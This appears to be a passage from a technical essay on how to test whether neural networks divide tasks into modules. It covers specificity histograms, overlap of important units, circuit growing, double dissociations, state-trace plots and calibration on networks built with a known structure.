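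The choice of scale can create peaks. Specificity compresses all large ratios into the ends of its range, so a ratio of 20 becomes 0.90 and a ratio of 200 becomes 0.99. If ln(a/b) follows a bell curve centred on 0, with no boundary anywhere, the histogram of s still has two peaks when the standard deviation is above √2 (a ratio of about 4). With a standard deviation of 2, the peaks are at ±0.96, and each is almost twice as high as the middle. Two peaks are therefore good evidence for modules only if they also appear in a histogram of ln(a/b).

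The histogram of s can take several shapes when skills are not located in particular neurons. Suppose each task relies on k features, each a random direction across many neurons, and the harm to a task is proportional to the feature strength it loses. If k is 1, the histogram again has peaks at both ends, and 29 per cent of neurons have values beyond ±0.9. If k is 2, it is flat. For larger k, it narrows around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(k + 1), or 0.2 for 24 features. The histogram can therefore have a narrow peak at 0 even when the two tasks are perfectly separable along other directions.

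Neuroscientists have drawn such histograms for small recurrent networks that perform many short tasks, such as remembering the direction of a stimulus or responding in the opposite direction. They usually plot the variance of a unit's activity across stimuli instead of harm, which measures how the unit responds rather than how much a task depends on it. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) adapted this measure from earlier work on networks trained on 20 tasks.

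In that earlier work, the histogram's shape depended on the pair of tasks, so the same network fitted the sharp picture for some pairs and the graded picture for another. When one task was to choose the stronger of two stimuli and the other was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, the histogram had two peaks at the ends and few units in between. For two decision tasks that differed only in which type of stimulus to ignore, it had three peaks. Removing either private group made the network fail only at that group's task, while removing the shared group harmed every decision task. For a simple decision and one of these context-dependent decisions, the histogram was a single broad hump.

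The activation function affected the result more than any other setting. With functions that have no upper limit, more than 80 per cent of the networks had more than five clusters of units. With functions that level off, about 80 per cent had only two, the minimum the method could return. A typical histogram for two tasks then had one narrow peak. Training the networks on tasks one after another, while protecting the weights that earlier tasks needed, also changed the three-peaked histogram to one with a strong peak in the middle.

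Driscoll and colleagues add a reason to take the narrow peaks seriously. They trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for dynamical motifs, recurring patterns of activity that each carry out one step of a task, such as holding a direction in memory. Networks of every design they tried reused motifs across tasks. When they restricted activations to positive values, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster caused a correspondingly limited deficit. A network can therefore reuse the same parts of a computation whether or not those parts correspond to clusters of units. Networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs between two related tasks, so limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing.

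*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies the same formula to every pair of tasks in 20 networks, then checks the clusters in one network by silencing each cluster in turn. This is a reasonable compromise when removing units one at a time would take too long.

### Overlap between the most important units

A cheaper test ranks all units by their importance for A, ranks them again for B, and compares the two top sets. A single cut-off is arbitrary, so the researcher repeats the comparison at every cut-off q, the fraction of units in each set. Two random sets have q² of the units in common and 2q − q² in at least one, so their expected Jaccard index is

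J_chance = q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

This is 5 per cent at q = 0.1, 33 per cent at q = 0.5 and 82 per cent at q = 0.9. The highest overlap one can expect is that between two rankings for the same task from separate data, J_same. The corrected overlap is then

(J − J_chance) / (J_same − J_chance)

which is 0 at chance and 1 when the two tasks overlap as much as one task overlaps with itself.

For two tasks, this curve measures sharing but can't show whether units are graded. In both the sharp network with half its units for each task and the evenly graded network, the top sets have no units in common until q reaches 0.5, and then they share 2q − 1 of the network. In the sharp network, each set includes some of the other task's units once q passes 0.5. In the evenly graded network, A's set contains the units from 1 − q to 1 and B's contains those from 0 to q, so they overlap beyond the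 same point. The curves are identical because a ranking doesn't record how much more important one unit is than the next.

Overlap is more informative with many tasks, because researchers can count how many top sets include each unit. If modules are sharp and share a common pool, most units should be in very few sets or in nearly all of them. Graded units should often have intermediate counts.

In a conference abstract, *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) report such counts for AlexNet, an older image classifier. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 categories. In layer 6, the first fully connected layer, a circuit kept 5.2 per cent of the links on average, so the average link appeared in 52 circuits. If the links had been chosen at random, nearly all of them would have appeared in between about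 30 and 75 circuits. The median link appeared in only 3, so the more widely used half must have appeared in about 100 circuits or more on average. Most links are therefore quite specialised and a minority serve many categories, although a smooth but very lopsided distribution would also have a low median.

The researchers also compared the combined circuits for animate and inanimate categories. The two separated gradually through the early layers. In the later fully connected layers, the distribution had two peaks, and many links appeared almost exclusively in one group's circuits. These results show how often a link appears in circuits, not how much harm removing it does, but they suggest that one network can have graded organisation in some layers and sharp organisation in others.

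The overlap expected by chance also varies by layer. The AlexNet circuits kept about 93 per cent of the weights in layer 1, where two random circuits would have a Jaccard index of 87 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent in layer 6. An earlier paper, *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025), used one index for each pair of whole circuits and no chance baseline. It found that some pairs were highly separable and most were very similar, but part of that similarity may come from layers where the circuits kept so many weights that they had to overlap.

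At the other extreme, *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks shared almost all their retained weights between targets. The networks steered a simulated vehicle towards a chosen sea creature, or a simpler agent towards objects of a chosen colour. The researchers froze the weights and trained a mask for each target. Of the weights that at least one mask kept, 97 to 98 per cent were in every mask and about 1.5 per cent were specific to one target. Even four random masks that each kept 87 per cent of the weights would have only 58 per cent in common, so chance can't account for this overlap.

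More than 80 per cent of the target-specific weights were connected to the inputs that tell the network which target to seek. The network seems to have learned one navigation skill and to use these inputs to select the target, as expected when the tasks differ only in the target. But Liu and colleagues report the overlap for only one mask size per environment, and those masks removed only 13 and 33 per cent of the weights. A stronger penalty on mask size might have removed many shared weights that contribute little.

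### Growing a circuit

A sufficiency sweep runs in the opposite direction to pruning. The researcher starts with every unit switched off, restores units in order of their importance for task A, and measures both tasks after each step. If P_A(q) and P_B(q) are the performances after restoring a fraction q of the units, a summary that doesn't depend on one circuit size is

selectivity = ∫₀¹ [P_A(q) − P_B(q)] dq

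Another test is to restore pruned units in order of their importance to task A, plot the recovery of tasks A and B against the fraction of units restored, and measure the area between the two curves. If performance is proportional to the importance restored, this area is 0.5 for a sharp network with two halves, 0.33 for an evenly graded one, and 0 when units are restored at random. When A reaches 90 per cent, B is still at 0 in the sharp network but at 47 per cent in the graded one. A pool of units that both tasks use can make a sharp network look graded. If skills are not located in particular units, the two tasks should recover together.

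In a network where units' contributions add up, growing a circuit gives no more information than pruning, because restoring the units most specific to A produces the same networks as pruning the units most specific to B. Growing is informative when units interact, because it can find a spare copy that removing single units would miss.

*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* applies both tests to the same clusters of neurons. It disables each cluster in turn and measures performance on every task, then repeats the measurements with only that cluster active. If a cluster is both necessary and sufficient for a task, the network should fail the task without it and perform the task with it alone. The study found that a cluster's role in a task could differ a good deal depending on the type of input.

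Andrade and Konkle's method shows how much the details of such a test matter. They scored each connection in AlexNet by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the category's output unit, averaged over images. For each category, they then removed the lowest-scoring connections until the circuit's accuracy fell below a threshold. They measured accuracy by replacing the full network's output for that category with the circuit's output and subtracting false alarms. The circuits kept 90.9 per cent of the original accuracy on new images, with an average sparsity of 45.3 per cent. But the full network still supplied the other 999 outputs, so each circuit only had to compute one number rather than recognise an object by itself.

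Andrade and colleagues later pruned positive and negative links separately and improved how pruning was shared among layers. Circuits then needed only 6 per cent of the network. The circuit sizes found in such studies therefore depend on the quality of the search as well as on the network. The new circuits were also 2 per cent more accurate than the unpruned network. A circuit that exactly reproduced the network's computation would repeat its mistakes, so at least part of what these circuits compute must differ from what the full network computes.

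Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, try to avoid creating such new solutions. They argue that setting units to zero or to their average can lead a search to a circuit that compensates for the unusual activations, instead of the one the model normally uses. Their method mixes two runs of the model:

m · (activation on the real prompt) + (1 − m) · (activation on an altered prompt)

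The real prompt may say, for example, that a war started in 1950, and the altered one that it started in 1901. Training drives the mask m for each unit towards 0 or 1. In GPT-2, the circuits for three simple tasks left out between 74 and 91 per cent of the neurons in the first layer of the feed-forward blocks and still gave the correct answer 96 to 99 per cent of the time. Methods that cut connections between whole heads and blocks had left out few or none of these neurons.

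However, the units outside such a circuit still carry activity from a very similar prompt, including whatever the model needs to produce English. The circuit therefore contains what distinguishes the two prompts, which can be much less than the task requires.

A sufficiency sweep should also record how closely a circuit's probabilities match the full model's, as accuracy alone can miss large differences. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, report that 1 to 7 per cent of a language model's weights and connections can preserve 93 to 100 per cent of its performance on a task. Haider and colleagues ran that method, DiscoGP, on GPT-2. On completing a sentence with the right name, the DiscoGP circuit was 93 per cent accurate and the circuit from their own method was 96 per cent accurate. But the divergence between the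 circuit's probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 if they are identical, was 6.7 for DiscoGP and 0.5 for their method. Haider and colleagues were comparing a competing method with their own, but their results show that a circuit can give the same answers as the full model with very different probabilities.

### What a double dissociation can establish

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what two opposite patterns of damage reveal. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a classic example from reading. One patient could read every regular word and invented word but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers inferred that the brain has one module for spelling rules and another for whole words.

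A graded system can produce the same pattern. In the row of eleven units, for example, removing two units from one end harms mainly task A, and removing two from the other end harms mainly task B. According to Bullinaria, Tim Shallice listed several such systems in 1988, including overlapping processing regions, coupled systems, and maps in which neighbouring places do similar work.

Differences in severity can also imitate a double dissociation when both tasks depend on one resource. Suppose mild damage leaves 80 per cent of the resource, with performance at 80 per cent on A and 95 on B. Severe damage leaves 30 per cent, with performance at 30 per cent on A and 10 on B. The mildly damaged network is worse at A than at B, while the severely damaged one is worse at B than at A. But mild damage leaves both tasks better off than severe damage does. To rule this out, the two lesions have to cross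 over:

P_A(lesion 1) < P_A(lesion 2) and P_B(lesion 1) > P_B(lesion 2)

The researcher should also match the lesions for severity, stopping one sweep when performance on A has fallen by a chosen share and the other when performance on B has fallen by the same share. Severe lesions are more informative than mild ones. In the evenly graded network, halving performance on the target task hardly affects the retained task, but reducing it by 90 per cent lowers performance on the retained task by 47 per cent. In a sharp network without a common pool, the retained task loses nothing even when the target task loses 90 per cent.

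Selecting lesions by their results can also produce false dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve. Suppose the difference in harm to tasks A and B after random damage follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 1,000 random lesions, about 23 will harm A by at least 10 points more than B, and another 23 will do the reverse. A researcher who reports one lesion from each tail has a double dissociation but no evidence of two mechanisms. Choosing the lesions with one set of test questions and measuring them with another removes the part of this problem that comes from noisy tests, and reporting the whole distribution deals with the rest.

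Small networks are especially prone to false dissociations. Bullinaria reports that damage to small networks without separate modules could produce convincing dissociations in either direction, because individual units acted almost as modules. The relevant number is the share of a neuron's total input that comes from one unit j:

C = w_j h_j / Σ_k w_k h_k

where h_k is the activation of unit k and w_k is the weight of its connection. If C is small for every unit, no single loss matters much. It can exceed 1, though, when other inputs cancel most of unit j's contribution. In Bullinaria's example, this was common in a network with 30 hidden units and rare in one with 100. The false double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, but avoiding them could take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for the task. Modern language models are far larger than these networks,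 but a few of their weights are vital to everything, so size alone doesn't guarantee that every contribution is small.

A single dissociation remained even in larger networks, because items that followed a rule survived damage better than exceptions. Frequent items also survived better than rare ones, and when Bullinaria trained a network on some exceptions 20 times as often as on some regular items, the exceptions became more robust for much of the damage. Because regularity and frequency affect performance at different rates, general damage to a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent exceptions and rare regular items. Code and prose probably differ in both regularity and frequency, so a careful test would compare parts of each that the intact model predicts equally well.

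A different objection applies to *Double dissociation without modularity*, in which David Plaut damaged a network that linked the spelling of 40 words to their meanings. Removing connections from the spelling units mainly harmed performance on abstract words, while removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which correct errors in the meaning, mainly harmed performance on concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up units. Both kinds of word used both pathways, but in different proportions. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that standard reasoning would have inferred a separate module for each kind. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is only about whether to call the pathways modules. The example is relevant to pruning because it shows that a network can have distinct parts and still divide its tasks between them by degree.

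Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. This conclusion is probably too pessimistic for artificial networks, where researchers can repeat a lesion thousands of times, vary its severity and undo it.

### State-trace plots

The pattern of many lesions is more informative than two chosen ones. A state-trace plot shows each lesion as a point, with performance on A on one axis and performance on B on the other, and omits the lesion's size. A pruning trajectory is already such a plot, so the test is to draw two trajectories on the same axes, one from a pruning sweep aimed at A and the other from one aimed at B.

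Suppose performance on both tasks depends on a single resource p, so that P_A = g₁(p) and P_B = g₂(p), where both functions rise with p. Each value of P_A then fixes p, which fixes P_B. The points (P_A, P_B) must therefore all lie on one rising curve, however the network is damaged and however differently the two tasks respond. If different kinds of damage produce different curves, a single resource can't explain the results.

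Separate curves show that a network has more than one resource, but not that it has modules, because graded units can produce them too. In the evenly graded network, a sweep aimed at A leaves B at 96 per cent when A has fallen to 64 per cent, while a sweep aimed at B leaves B at only 16 per cent when A has fallen to the same level. These curves are far apart, although the network has no boundaries. The double dissociation between harmful responses and refusal, however convincing, shows by itself only that there is more than one resource.

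If skills aren't located in particular neurons, both neuron sweeps could follow the same curve as random pruning, even though sweeps along the right directions would follow separate curves. A single curve therefore shows only that removing neurons can't separate the tasks.

Real trajectories are noisy, so the researcher needs to measure how far they depart from a single curve. The simplest approach is to fit the best single rising curve to all the points from both sweeps, add up the squared distances from it, and repeat the calculation with resampled test questions. If the sum stays larger than noise could produce, a single curve does not describe the data.

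Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a related criterion, reversed association, after arguing that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. It requires one pair of conditions between which performance on both tasks changes in the same direction, and another pair between which it changes in opposite directions. The evenly graded network meets it too. Removing half the network's units at random lowers performance on both tasks to about 50 per cent, while changing from a mild lesion aimed at task A to an equal one aimed at task B raises performance on A and lowers it on B.

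According to Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence*, a reversed association rules out a single process if performance on each task always moves in one direction as that process becomes more efficient, but it doesn't show that two processes can vary independently. In their counterexample, the efficiency p of one process fixes the other at −p², and performance on one task depends on their sum, p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the other task rises with p, both tasks improve at first, then the first worsens while the other keeps improving, although p alone determines performance on both. This can't happen if all the relationships run in the same direction, and a crossover between two lesions is then enough to rule out a single process.

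Pruning doesn't always satisfy that condition. Removing weights that suppress a behaviour strengthens it, and accuracy sometimes rises late in a sweep. Before interpreting a state-trace plot, researchers should check that performance on both tasks falls steadily under random pruning, and score the weights that support a task separately from those that oppose it.

### Networks with a known structure

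Nobody knows the true organisation of a large language model, so researchers can't check whether a test that finds modules in one is right. They can instead calibrate each test on networks they have built to fit one of the three pictures. They would run the test without knowing which network is which, and count how often it gives the right result at different sizes and levels of noise.

A researcher can easily build a sharply modular network by training two networks separately, placing them side by side, and leaving all connections between them at zero. Adding a block of units that both tasks use creates a common pool of known size.

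To build a graded network, the researcher can give each unit a fixed share x and multiply its output by x before it reaches task A's readout and by 1 − x before it reaches task B's. Training could cancel these factors by making some weights larger, so the researcher has to limit the size of the weights and then confirm the shares by removing units one at a time.

A network without located skills can be made from a sharp one by rotating its activations. If h is the list of activations at a point where no activation function intervenes, the researcher replaces it with Rh, where R is a rotation, and applies the reverse rotation before the next layer reads it. The outputs don't change, because

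RᵀR h = h

After the rotation, every neuron at that point is a mixture of the original ones. A good test should find no modules among the neurons but recover them along the original directions. If it gives the same result before and after the rotation, it can't distinguish sharp modules from skills that have no location.

Calibration is especially useful when rankings are noisy, because noise can give a sharp network exactly the same trajectory as a graded one. Researchers can add known amounts of noise to the scores to find out how accurate the scores must be for the distribution of specificity to distinguish the two kinds of network.

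Bullinaria's networks are a partial example. They had no built-in modules, so the strong double dissociation that appeared in small networks and vanished in larger ones was a false sign of modularity. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* comes close to the opposite case. It compares networks trained with and without a wiring penalty to recognise human movements. Four distinct groups of connections emerged only with the penalty, and the effect of removing a group varied widely between types of movement. Removing either of two of the groups did not reduce accuracy at recognising falls and could even improve it.

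However, a wiring penalty controls only how connections are grouped, and grouped connections don't guarantee that the groups do different work. The grouping therefore can't serve as the known answer in a test of functional modularity. Such a test needs networks designed with specific roles for their units.

The table gives predictions for two tasks unless otherwise noted. The percentages hold if performance is proportional to the importance of the remaining units. "Directions" are combinations of neurons that match the features a task uses.

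| Test | Sharp modules | Graded units | No location in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of specificity | Separate peaks in both s and ln(a/b), with a peak at 0 for a common pool | One broad hump in ln(a/b), wider than with shuffled labels | Shape varies with the number of features, often a narrow peak at 0; separate peaks for directions |
| Overlap of top units | Below chance without a common pool; across many tasks, units appear in very few sets or nearly all | Can match the sharp curve for two tasks; across many tasks, intermediate counts are common | No fixed value for neurons; low for directions if the tasks use different features |
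| Growing a circuit for A to 90% | B stays at 0, or higher with a common pool | B reaches about 47% | B recovers with A for neurons, but not for directions |
| Matched lesions, 90% loss on the target | Retained task loses nothing, or more with a common pool | Retained task loses about 47% | Both tasks suffer similarly from neuron lesions; directions separate them |
| State-trace plot of opposite sweeps | Two curves | Two curves | One curve for neurons; two for directions |
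| Network to build for calibration | Two separately trained networks side by side | Units with fixed shares in each task | A sharp network with rotated activations |
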